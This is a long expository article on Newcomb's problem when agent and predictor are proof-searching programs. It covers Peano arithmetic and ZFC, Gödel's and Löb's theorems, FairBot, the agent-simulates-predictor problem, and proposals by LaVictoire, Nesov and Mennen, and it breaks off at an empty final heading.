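# Newcomb's problem with a logically uncertain predictor: when an agent should one-box despite its own reasoning

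## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that proves theorems

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which action is rational for an agent given its beliefs and desires. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers still argue about it because two ordinary rules of choice, which agree in nearly every other case, give opposite answers here. Later writers replaced the predictor with a computer program that searches for mathematical proofs. This adds a difficulty, because the agent must now decide how far to believe the predictor's axioms and its own reasoning about them.

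An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can one-box (take only box B) or two-box (take both). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The agent knows all of this when it chooses.

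| | Box B holds $1,000,000 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument is that two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns, so the agent seems better off with both boxes whatever the predictor did. But the predictor's record favours one-boxing, since agents who one-box nearly always get a million dollars and agents who two-box nearly always get $1,000. In 1974 Martin Gardner turned over his Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who had read the letters that readers sent in about the puzzle. Of the first 148, 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, and 22 called the set-up impossible or proposed some way to cheat. Nozick also corrected the common misreading that people who defend two-boxing are trying to outwit the predictor. They expect to find box B empty and still think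 it right to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives their usual answer to the complaint that one-boxers end up richer, which is that this odd problem happens to reward irrational behaviour.

### A predictor made of code

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its prediction. Nozick suggested that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains, or God. For a logician, it is more useful to treat the agent as a computer program and the predictor as a second program that has the agent's source code. The predictor starts from a fixed set of axioms and checks possible proofs one by one for a proof of the sentence "this agent takes only box B". If it finds one, it puts the million in box B. If it reaches some very large limit on proof length without finding one, it leaves box B empty. Without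 the limit, the search would run forever whenever no such proof exists.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program of this kind, which they called FairBot. It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* puts a proof-searching predictor into Newcomb's problem. This predictor looks for a proof of either choice, acts on the first one it finds, and leaves the box empty if it finds neither. If the axioms are consistent, this is equivalent to looking only for proofs of one-boxing.

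With such a predictor, the contents of box B are a mathematical fact. Newcomb considered a related variant, reported by Nozick, in which the predictor writes down a term for some whole number and leaves it in the box, and the player gets the million only if the number is prime. Nobody's choice can make a number prime, though it might have some bearing on which number the predictor wrote. When the agent and the predictor are both programs, what each does follows from the text of the two programs, just as the primality of 7 follows from arithmetic. The agent still has to choose, because it does not yet know how its own computation will come out.

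### Theories, consistency and soundness

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. Its theorems are the sentences that follow from the axioms in finitely many steps. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and induction. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), where Sx is the number after x. From these, S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, which is how PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2. A program can search for proofs because a machine can check each step without interpreting the symbols.

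PA can also prove statements about programs. If we give every string of symbols a number, "program p halts with output 1" becomes a long statement about numbers. If the program does halt with output 1, PA proves it, if only by writing out the run step by step. The proof may be far longer than any predictor would search for.

ZFC, the usual set theory, is much stronger than PA. Most mathematicians, if asked, would say they work in it. In ZFC, numbers are defined as sets. Zero is the empty set, one is the set whose only member is zero, and so on. Under this translation, ZFC proves everything that PA proves.

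A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, that is, both a sentence and its negation. PA with the extra axiom "0 = 1" is inconsistent, since PA already proves that 0 and 1 differ. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. To see why, suppose a theory proves both P and not-P, and take any sentence Q. P implies "P or Q", and "P or Q" together with not-P implies Q. The theory therefore proves "this agent takes only box B", whatever the agent in fact does. A predictor with inconsistent axioms fills the box for every agent, provided its search goes far enough to reach the contradiction.

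A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, which is a stricter requirement than consistency. A sound theory must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory may still prove a false sentence without proving a contradiction.

Consistency is enough, though, to prevent one kind of mistake about a program that halts. If the agent two-boxes, PA proves that it does, because the steps of its run can be written out as a proof. Any theory that includes PA and also proves that the agent one-boxes is therefore inconsistent. So a predictor whose axioms are consistent and include those of PA never fills box B for an agent that two-boxes. It can still leave the box empty for an agent that one-boxes, if the proof is too long for it to find.

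Here, one theory is "stronger" than another if it proves that the other is sound, as ZFC does for PA. Logicians also use the word more broadly, for instance when one theory includes another and proves the other consistent but not sound.

### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Under Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes PA and a program could list its axioms.

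If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA proved G, it would also prove that it proves G, because PA can check proofs. It would then prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, which means G is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved "PA is consistent", it would prove G and therefore be inconsistent.

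A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* gives the practical example of software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. At first glance, Gödel's theorem rules out a program that accepts proofs in the same logic that was used to prove the program correct.

The boxes give a smaller example. Take an agent whose entire code is "take both boxes". PA proves in a line or two that this agent two-boxes. Does PA prove that it has no proof of the opposite? It does not. If PA were inconsistent it would have such a proof, since it would prove everything, so to show that there is none is to show that PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues make this observation about a program that always defects. They also show the cure, which is to add "PA is consistent" as a new axiom. They call the resulting theory PA+1; it does prove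 that PA has no proof of the opposite. But PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, which takes PA+2, and so on without end. (With a limit on the length of proofs, PA can settle the matter by checking every proof up to the limit. The agent would then have to repeat the predictor's whole search.)

Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent without being sound. If PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a theory with a false axiom but no contradiction. A contradiction would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which the theorem rules out. A reasoner who used these axioms would believe something false and could never discover the error by logic alone.

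Löb's theorem extends the result from contradictions to any sentence whatever. It concerns sentences of the form "if PA proves P, then P". Anybody who trusts PA will accept these for every P without a second thought. The theorem, which holds for any theory that includes PA, is that PA proves "if PA proves P, then P" only when it already proves P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable", Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write it as

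□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". Then PA with not-P added as an axiom proves "PA does not prove P". PA does not prove P exactly when this enlarged theory is consistent, since a contradiction derived from not-P would give a proof of P. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Not-P therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves P.

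Löb's theorem has two consequences for an agent in Newcomb's problem. The first is a limitation: PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves. The second is that, surprisingly, proofs can exist where one would expect a stalemate. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, and the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that box B is full. Each action seems to depend on the other happening first. Now let P be the sentence "box B is full and the agent one-boxes". If PA proves P, it proves both halves, so the predictor fills the box and the agent one-boxes, which makes P true. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, so the agent one-boxes and receives the million.

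Barasz and colleagues give this argument for two FairBots, each of which cooperates only if it proves that the other does, and credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev. They add that the argument still holds when the length of proofs is limited, if the limit is large enough. It can also hold when the FairBots use different axioms. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent", although the two theories contradict each other.

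### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Logical uncertainty is having a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a mathematical claim that one has not settled. For example, nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, so a sensible person would put the probability that it is a 7 at about one in ten. The definition of pi determines the digit, and a long enough calculation would reveal it without any empirical evidence. The uncertainty comes entirely from not having done that calculation.

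The standard rules of probability don't allow for logical uncertainty. They give probability 1 to everything that follows from what a reasoner already accepts, so a reasoner who obeyed them perfectly would know every digit of pi from the start. Demski and Garrabrant list how to combine logic with probability among the open problems for reasoners that are smaller than the world they think about. One can still assign probabilities to logical claims without a finished theory, as people do when they bet on whether a conjecture will turn out true.

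"The axioms of ZFC are consistent" is a claim of the same sort. Either some string of symbols is a proof of 0 = 1 from those axioms or no string is, whatever the physical world is like. But the claim is harder to settle than a digit of pi, which takes a long but finite calculation. A search through proofs could find a contradiction but could never rule one out, because there are always longer proofs left to check. If the claim is limited to proofs up to a given length, a finite calculation can settle it too. For the unlimited claim, an agent has only indirect evidence. Mathematicians have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. But Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic also seemed sound until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction in them. An agent might reasonably be 99% sure that ZFC is consistent, or a good deal surer than that.

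An agent that reasons in PA cannot do better by finding a proof that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves everything that PA does, so if PA proved that ZFC is consistent, ZFC would prove it too. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

### Expected payoffs, evidential and causal

An agent with probabilities needs a rule for turning them into a choice. The rule behind the case for one-boxing is to maximise conditional expected utility. For each action a, the agent takes the payoff u(a, s) in every possible state of the world s, weights it by the probability of that state given that it does a, and adds up the results:

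EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s), where P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a).

Decision theorists call this evidential decision theory, because it treats the action as evidence about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes, and let each dollar count equally. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q on average, and two-boxing is worth 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q). At q = 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The two are equal at q = 0.5005, a threshold that many of Gardner's correspondents worked out themselves. One-boxing is therefore the better choice on this view even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

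The formula divides by P(a), the probability that the agent takes action a. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, if the agent becomes certain that it will not take a, then P(a) is zero and the expected utility of a is 0/0, which is undefined. The agent can therefore compare its options only while it remains at least slightly unsure which one it will take. This matters a good deal for agents that can read their own code.

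Causal decision theory replaces P(s | a) with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent were to do a, and it counts only the action's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias: a toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will, but does not cause it to. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has already acted, so the causal calculation treats the contents of the box as fixed. If p is the agent's probability that box B is full, then p is the same for both actions. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more however accurate the predictor is. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that this leaves out connections that are logical but not causal. Their example is a pair of identical deterministic programs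 playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither program can affect the other, but one cannot cooperate while the other defects. A predictor that proves theorems about the agent's code has the same sort of logical connection to the agent, as long as its proofs are correct.

The answer then depends on who can check that last condition. An agent that reasons in ZFC can prove that a predictor using PA never proves anything false. If the agent instead reasons in PA and the predictor in ZFC, the agent cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. They probably are, and in that case two-boxing earns $1,000. If they are not, box B may be full whatever the agent does, in which case two-boxing earns $1,001,000. A comment under *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* notes that one could argue for two-boxing because the agent's theory does not prove that the predictor's theory is consistent.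 The agent's own choice may even affect how likely it thinks that consistency is. What should an agent do when the predictor's axioms are stronger than its own?

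## Stronger axioms against more computing power

One program can reason better than another by starting from stronger axioms or by searching for longer, and neither advantage provides everything the other does. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, but a program that searches for proofs in PA will never find a proof of this, however long it runs, unless PA is inconsistent. Now suppose that a third program halts with output 1 after a trillion steps. A long enough search in PA will find a proof that lists the steps of this run, while a program that reasons in ZFC but gives up after a million symbols may well find no proof. In Newcomb's problem, the outcome depends on which advantage the agent has and which the predictor has.

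Neither stronger axioms nor more computing power matters much if the predictor simply runs the agent's code and looks at the result. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Vladimir Slepnev's post on an idea he worked out with Vladimir Nesov, treats this case. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once whether a given program will ever stop, so it can find out whether a given sentence has a proof. For each action, the agent looks for a payoff that provably follows, and it takes the action with the highest one. The game's code fills box B exactly when the agent's program returns "one-box". Anyone who reads that code can prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, without knowing how the agent decides. A further rule makes the agent take any action it has proved it will not take, which prevents proofs of other payoffs as long as the theory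 is sound. The agent therefore one-boxes and gets the million.

A comment under the post distinguishes "fair" problems like this one, where the consequences of each action are easy to prove, from problems that are even slightly unfair, for which there was "no good story". One of its two examples of unfairness is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction itself.

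### An agent that can run its predictor

The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed that version, now called "agent simulates predictor", in April 2010 on a small mailing list about decision theory. He distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma examples that Wei Dai and others had discussed.

Drescher's predictor is fairly weak. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has, rather than running the agent's code in detail. The agent has enough power to run the predictor from start to finish. It follows updateless decision theory (UDT), Dai's proposal that an agent should ask which output of its own computation would lead to the best results.

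The agent first runs the predictor and learns the prediction. The prediction then has probability 1, so conditioning on one-boxing or two-boxing does not change the probability that box B is full. Conditional expected utility therefore ranks two-boxing $1,000 ahead, as the causal calculation does, and the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can work this out from its general knowledge of the agent, without simulating anything, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves box B empty.

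The agent ends up with $1,000, as it correctly predicted from its own simulation. Drescher pointed out that it would do better with a decision theory that does not two-box here, provided the predictor can tell that it does not. An agent too slow to run the predictor might have received the million.

Only the agent runs the other program, so the setup is not circular. The predictor reaches its answer by a short general argument and stops, and the agent has time to repeat that argument before choosing.

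In 2011 Slepnev published a formal version. His agent generates every proof up to some length M and takes the action for which it has proved the greatest payoff. His predictor generates every proof up to a much smaller length N, and fills or empties the box according to any proof it finds about the agent's choice. To make up for its shorter search, the predictor has an extra axiom stating that the agent's theory is consistent.

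The predictor can then reason as follows. The agent has time to run the predictor, so it will find a proof that box B contains X dollars, where X is either 0 or 1,000,000. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + 1,000. If it still one-boxes, it must also have proved that one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000. But if the agent one-boxes, its theory can prove that it does by writing out the run, and so proves two different payoffs for the same game. The theory would then be inconsistent, which the predictor's extra axiom rules out. So the agent two-boxes. The predictor can reach this conclusion without knowing X, and it then leaves box B empty, which makes X zero.

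Slepnev did not specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. The natural repair is to have it leave the box empty, as in the set-up with FairBot-style predictors. The extra axiom then makes less difference than one might expect. With the axiom, the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty. Without it, the predictor could not complete the proof and would leave the box empty by default, so the agent would still get $1,000.

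Giving the agent a matching axiom to make the problem fairer, that the predictor's theory is consistent, would make both theories inconsistent. Call the agent's theory S and the predictor's theory T, and suppose that each proves the other consistent. If S were inconsistent, T could prove this from the derivation of a contradiction in S, and since T also proves that S is consistent, T would be inconsistent as well. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves "if T is consistent, then S is consistent". S also proves that T is consistent, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it must be inconsistent. The same argument applies to T. So if two programs both reason from consistent axioms, at most one of them can have a proof that the other's axioms are consistent.

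Extra predictive power can also hurt an agent in games other than Newcomb's problem. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses a game of Slepnev's in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars; otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT program that predicts people very well. She has only a vague idea of how the program works, but she knows that it predicts well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the program will predict this and write 1, since that is then the best it can do. So she writes 9 and collects $9, while the program, despite being the better predictor, writes 1 and collects $1.

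### What ZFC can prove about a long search in PA

In Drescher's problem and Slepnev's version, the agent has more computing power and the predictor has some other kind of insight. In the post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire gave one program stronger axioms and the other more computing power. The first searches the theory ZFC for proofs up to a length N, and the second searches the weaker theory PA with no limit on length. He considered both the case where the agent has the stronger axioms and the case where the predictor does.

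A() is the output of the agent's program, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and U() is the payoff in dollars. The agent searches the proofs available to it up to four times. It first looks for a proof of "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,001,000" or of "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,001,000". If it finds neither, it repeats the search with a payoff of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It stops at the first proof it finds and takes the action named in it. If all four searches fail, it two-boxes.

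The agent works down from the highest payoff, so it takes an action with the best payoff it can prove. It doesn't check whether that payoff is plausible for the action. One-boxing cannot pay $1,001,000, but the agent would act on a proof that it does. The set-up therefore needs some guarantee that the agent won't find such proofs.

Both cases rest on a lemma about programs that return 1 or 2 and that ZFC can quickly prove to halt within a known number of steps. For any such program, ZFC has a short proof of

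A() = 1 ↔ □PA(A() = 1),

or in words, the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1.

The right-to-left direction of the lemma needs PA to be sound. ZFC can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, and it can prove that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of proof preserve truth. So it proves "if PA proves that A() = 1, then A() = 1". By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved that A() = 1. The left-to-right direction needs only that the program halts. If the program returns 1, the list of its steps can serve as a proof in PA, and ZFC can prove that such a list exists without writing it out.

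The ZFC proof is short because of that last point. LaVictoire puts its length at about the logarithm of the number of steps, which is roughly how many digits the number has. If the program may run for 10^100 steps, writing down that limit takes 101 digits. The PA proof is far longer because it needs at least one line for each step. A commenter noted that each line must also describe everything on the machine's tape, which may hold 10^100 symbols after that many steps. The obvious proof could then run to about 10^200 symbols, but a program that searches PA without a limit will still find it.

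### The agent with the stronger axioms

In LaVictoire's first case, the agent searches ZFC for proofs up to length N. The predictor searches all proofs in PA and acts on the first one it finds that the agent one-boxes or that it two-boxes. The predictor needs a halting oracle to determine that no such proof exists, though a search limit far larger than N would also work. LaVictoire claims that if N is large enough, the agent one-boxes and finds the box full.

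Because the agent's search has a limit, so does its running time, and the lemma applies to it. The agent can therefore prove, well within N, that it one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box if PA proves one-boxing, and PA can't prove two-boxing as well, since ZFC proves PA consistent. So ZFC proves two sentences about the payoffs:

- If A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000.
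- If A() = 2, then U() = 1,000.

The agent still starts by looking for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing does, it would two-box, and ZFC could prove that it did by writing out the run. From these two proofs, ZFC would prove that the payoff is $1,001,000, but from the second sentence above it would prove that the payoff is $1,000, which is a contradiction. A proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000 would produce a contradiction in the same way, using the first sentence. LaVictoire assumes, from outside the system, that ZFC is consistent, so neither proof exists and the first pass fails. The agent only has to search and find nothing; it doesn't have to prove beforehand that the pass will fail.

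On the second pass, the agent looks for a proof that an action leads to $1,000,000. A proof that two-boxing does so would again make ZFC inconsistent, so the agent can find only the proof for one-boxing, and it takes only box B. Because the agent's run is finite, PA proves that it one-boxed. The predictor finds that proof and fills the box.

The predictor in this case finds out what the agent does by brute-force search, without any insight into the agent. The agent is too slow to find out what the predictor does in the same way. It can infer the box's contents only from its own choice, using a proof that the predictor will predict that choice correctly.

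### The predictor with the stronger axioms

Suppose the predictor searches ZFC for proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all of PA. The predictor is now the program that halts within a known number of steps, so the lemma applies to it. If either ZFC or PA proves that the predictor fills the box, so does the other. The agent will therefore find a PA proof of what the box contains.

The predictor can work out what the agent will do with that proof. Whenever the agent finds a proof that an action leads to some payoff, it takes that action, and since PA is sound, it really does receive that payoff. There are two possibilities:

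- If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, so the agent's first pass succeeds and the agent receives $1,001,000. Only two-boxing can pay that much, so the agent two-boxes.
- If the box is empty, no action pays $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, so the first two passes find nothing. PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000, so the third pass succeeds and the agent receives $1,000. With an empty box, only two-boxing pays that, so again the agent two-boxes.

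This argument is short and uses the soundness of PA, which ZFC proves. The predictor finds the argument within its limit, concludes that the agent two-boxes, and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

The agent that reasons in PA can no longer link its choice to the prediction. An agent that reasons in ZFC could prove "if I one-box, the predictor will prove that I do, and the box will be full". The PA agent would have to prove "if I one-box, then ZFC proves it in at most N symbols". It can't do this by listing its own steps, because its search goes far beyond N and any proof that spells the search out would exceed the predictor's limit. PA also can't prove the reverse, that whatever ZFC proves about the agent is true. The agent can still run the predictor and treat the answer as a fact about the box.

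| | Agent has the stronger axioms | Predictor has the stronger axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC, up to length N | PA, without limit |
| Predictor searches | PA, without limit | ZFC, up to length N |
| Short proof in ZFC | The agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does | The predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that it does |
| Agent's choice | One-box | Two-box |
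| Box B | Full | Empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In both columns, the predictor is right and the agent takes the action with the best payoff it can prove. The program that searches ZFC can also prove that the other program will find out what the ZFC program does. This gives the ZFC program a reason to one-box if it is the agent, but a reason to expect two-boxing if it is the predictor.

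An agent might object that the second set-up is unfair, because a predictor with a limited search responds to how an agent reasons as well as to what it chooses. If the agent's entire code is "take only box B", ZFC proves in a few lines that it one-boxes, so the box is full. Another agent may also take only box B, but after a calculation so complicated that no proof shorter than N shows what it will choose, and it finds the box empty. A very weak predictor also hardly counts as a predictor. In the extreme case, its program is a single line that always leaves the box empty, with a programmer's comment explaining that this is because the agent will two-box. Nothing an agent does could affect this program's output, even though it "predicts" every two-boxer correctly.

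The complaint has some force against predictors near that extreme. It has much less against LaVictoire's, which fills the box for any agent it can prove will one-box and has a correct proof about the agent it faces. The agent gets an empty box because the way it uses its extra computing power leads it to two-box.

### The same result without time limits

The result can't depend on any particular choice of time limits, because it also holds when neither program has one. LaVictoire showed this in a follow-up post, using an idea that he credits to Jessica Taylor. He gave each program an oracle instead. One oracle answers whether ZFC proves a given sentence, and the other answers whether a theory called PA+Π1 does. PA+Π1 is PA with every true sentence of the form "for every number n, φ(n)" added as an axiom, where a finite calculation can check φ for any particular n. "PA is consistent" is a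 sentence of this kind, since it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction, and so is "this program never halts". Adding all the true ones as axioms in effect builds a halting oracle into the theory, so an oracle for PA+Π1 is one level higher than the ZFC oracle. ZFC still proves that PA+Π1 is sound. It also proves that if a true sentence combines sentences of this kind with "and", "or" and "not", then PA+Π1 proves it, because the true "for every n" sentences are axioms and each false one has a counterexample that PA can check. "The agent one-boxes" is such a combination, so the lemma still holds, and both cases have the same outcomes as before. The agent with the ZFC oracle one-boxes against a predictor with the higher oracle, and if they exchange oracles, the agent two-boxes and the box is empty.

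The predictor does need stronger axioms, but adding more consistency axioms to the single one in Slepnev's predictor isn't always enough. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* finds that PA+100, which is PA with a hundred layers of consistency axioms built up in the same way as PA+1 and PA+2, can't always settle what modal UDT will do. Modal UDT is the version of LaVictoire's agent that uses oracles. The post suggests that the predictor should use PA with true sentences of arithmetic as extra axioms, much as Taylor's version does.

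### What the agent can't prove about the predictor

Two-boxing may not even be a mistake for the agent with the weaker axioms because, as a commenter on LaVictoire's post noted, that agent's theory does not prove the predictor's theory consistent. The same is true in Slepnev's model. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent's theory proves "if I one-box, I get $0" but not "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". Proving both sentences or neither would be less troubling. If the theory proved both, they could be true together only if the agent doesn't one-box, so neither would tell it what one-boxing is worth. If it proved neither, the agent would at least have no definite figure to go on. As it is, the agent's only definite figure counts against one-boxing. The sentence it proves is true because the box is empty, but the box is empty because the predictor proved that this agent two-boxes.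 If the agent's code had led to one-boxing by a route that ZFC could follow in a short proof, the box would have been full.

Doubt about the predictor's axioms doesn't explain why this agent two-boxes, though. The predictor looks only at proofs up to length N, so only a contradiction with a proof that short could mislead it. There are finitely many such proofs, and the agent's search is long enough to check them all. If none of them derives a contradiction from ZFC, the agent can prove this in PA. It still two-boxes, because it learns from the same search that the box is empty.

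The doubt does matter for an agent that can't repeat the predictor's search. Such an agent could avoid it only if PA had a quicker way to prove that ZFC contains no short contradiction. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, studies when a theory of arithmetic has efficient proofs of this kind about a stronger theory. One result concerns pairs of theories for which a very weak theory of arithmetic proves "if the weaker theory of the pair is consistent, so is the stronger one". In such a pair, the weaker theory can rule out contradictions up to length n in the stronger one with proofs whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of n. PA and ZFC can't meet this condition. If they did, ZFC would also prove "if PA is consistent, so is ZFC", and since it proves that PA is consistent, it would prove its own consistency.

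An agent that searches PA for proofs up to length N may face a predictor with both advantages, the axioms of ZFC and a much longer search. The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent can prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will find the list of its steps and fill the box. It can't prove that the box will be empty if it two-boxes, because that depends on ZFC being consistent. It also won't find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 unless ZFC is inconsistent, because it would act on the proof and PA is sound. LaVictoire's order of search therefore leads it to one-box, because $1,000,000 is the best payoff it can prove.

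Most people who favour one-boxing would want this answer, but the agent reaches it without considering whether the predictor's axioms might be inconsistent. It cannot prove either of the two possible payoffs of two-boxing, so it ignores both. Because it acts only on proofs, it would make the same choice whether the chance of a contradiction in the axioms was one in a million or one in two, provided that a proof search in PA could not find one. To distinguish these cases, the agent needs a probability that the axioms are consistent for each action it could take, since its action may be evidence about them.

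## Choosing before the prediction has been worked out

An agent that can run its predictor faces a difficulty even if it has no doubts about the predictor's axioms. Its ranking of the two actions reverses once it knows the prediction. Suppose it starts out 99% confident that the predictor is right. Conditional expected utility then gives these values at each stage of its reasoning:

| What the agent knows | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
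|---|---|---|
| The predictor is right 99% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

The reasoning in the last two rows is correct at the moment of choice, but a predictor that can tell the agent will reason this way leaves box B empty. To get the million, the agent would have to one-box despite that reasoning.

Free information normally can't lower an agent's expected payoff, because the agent can always ignore it. This agent could ignore the prediction too, but under its own formula it takes both boxes once it knows the prediction, whether it learns it by running the predictor or by looking through the side of box B.

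The proposed remedy is to choose early, while the first row of the table still applies. The agent's reasoning must also be simple enough for the predictor to follow. A weak predictor can't follow a long calculation, even one that ends in one-boxing, but may be able to follow a short argument.

### Using a small part of the available computation

Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent should decide quickly, using a small fraction of its computing power and without running the predictor, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) sketches how such an agent might work, building on the rule that an agent takes any action it has proved it will not take.

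In its limited form, the rule covers only the first part of the agent's proof search. Take an ordinary Newcomb's problem in which the agent can prove, in at most L symbols each, that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000. If it checks proofs in order of length, it knows it will have found both once it has checked every proof of up to L symbols. Suppose it also found a misleading proof of at most L symbols, for example that one-boxing pays $0. Combining this with the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 would give a proof, little more than 2L symbols long, that the agent doesn't one-box. If the rule covers proofs of that length, the agent would respond by one-boxing, and its theory would have proved something false. So if the theory is sound, the agent finds no misleading proof before it decides.

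Nesov then applied the same trick to the prediction. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it finds none. The agent follows an extra rule: if it proves within its first M steps that the predictor will predict one-boxing, it two-boxes. If both theories are sound, the agent can't find such a proof, because the predictor would then have proved that the agent one-boxes when it actually two-boxes. So the agent can't learn in its first M steps that the box is full, but it may still prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will predict one-boxing. It can act on that conditional as soon as it finds it, and because its run is now short, the predictor may be able to prove what it does.

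Wei Dai objected that if the predictor predicts one-boxing, there is a proof of this that lists the predictor's steps, and an agent that checks every proof up to that length must find it. Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could do, so the agent stops before it reaches that proof.

The answer depends on the conditional proof being shorter than the simulation, which the sketch does not establish. Nesov said that proving that both programs one-box was an open problem. Another commenter pointed out that the step limit is part of the agent's code, so raising the limit might also lengthen the proofs that have to fit within it. Nesov agreed that it might, and said that the argument needs an upper bound on the length of these proofs. Dai also asked how an agent would recognise which parts of the world it should avoid predicting. Nesov tentatively answered that the agent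 might avoid predicting any fact outright, as long as it could still predict what would follow from each of its actions.

### Utilities from a logical-uncertainty engine

Alex Mennen's algorithm for the problem relies on a logical-uncertainty engine to supply the expected utility conditional on each output the agent could give. The agent chooses the output with the highest expected utility, early enough for the predictor to simulate the choice.

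Before the engine has worked out the prediction, it can still treat the agent's choice as evidence about what box B holds. Suppose it gives box B a 90% chance of being full if the agent one-boxes and a 10% chance if it two-boxes. One-boxing then has an expected value of $900,000, and two-boxing $101,000. The agent stops there and one-boxes, although with more time it could have calculated what the box holds.

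The algorithm works only if the engine produces probabilities of this kind. Mennen had no proof that the engine would produce them when the predictor has stronger axioms, because two-boxing might then count as evidence that those axioms are inconsistent.

He also conceded that the algorithm would not work as it stood if the agent had to output a simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. The agent can't produce that whole output early, because the simulation requires the long calculation it was supposed to put off. Mennen suggested that the agent look early on for ways to divide its output into pieces, so that it could choose the boxes quickly and leave the simulation for later. It would need some rule of thumb for which divisions to consider and how much computing power to spend on each, and it would adopt the division with the highest expected utility.

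This raises a question of self-trust, because the agent may have to prove that it will go on to output a correct simulation before it can know what a division is worth. Mennen proposed changing the algorithm further so that a separate subroutine, which the agent could reason about more easily, would output the simulation. The need for a further change didn't alarm him, because he had meant the algorithm as a minimal solution that behaves correctly for good reasons, not as a general one.

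He had no good answer to another variant, in which the simulation's result is a key the agent needs before it can act at all. Dividing the output doesn't help there, because the agent can't choose its boxes before it has the result.

### Choosing a policy at an early stage

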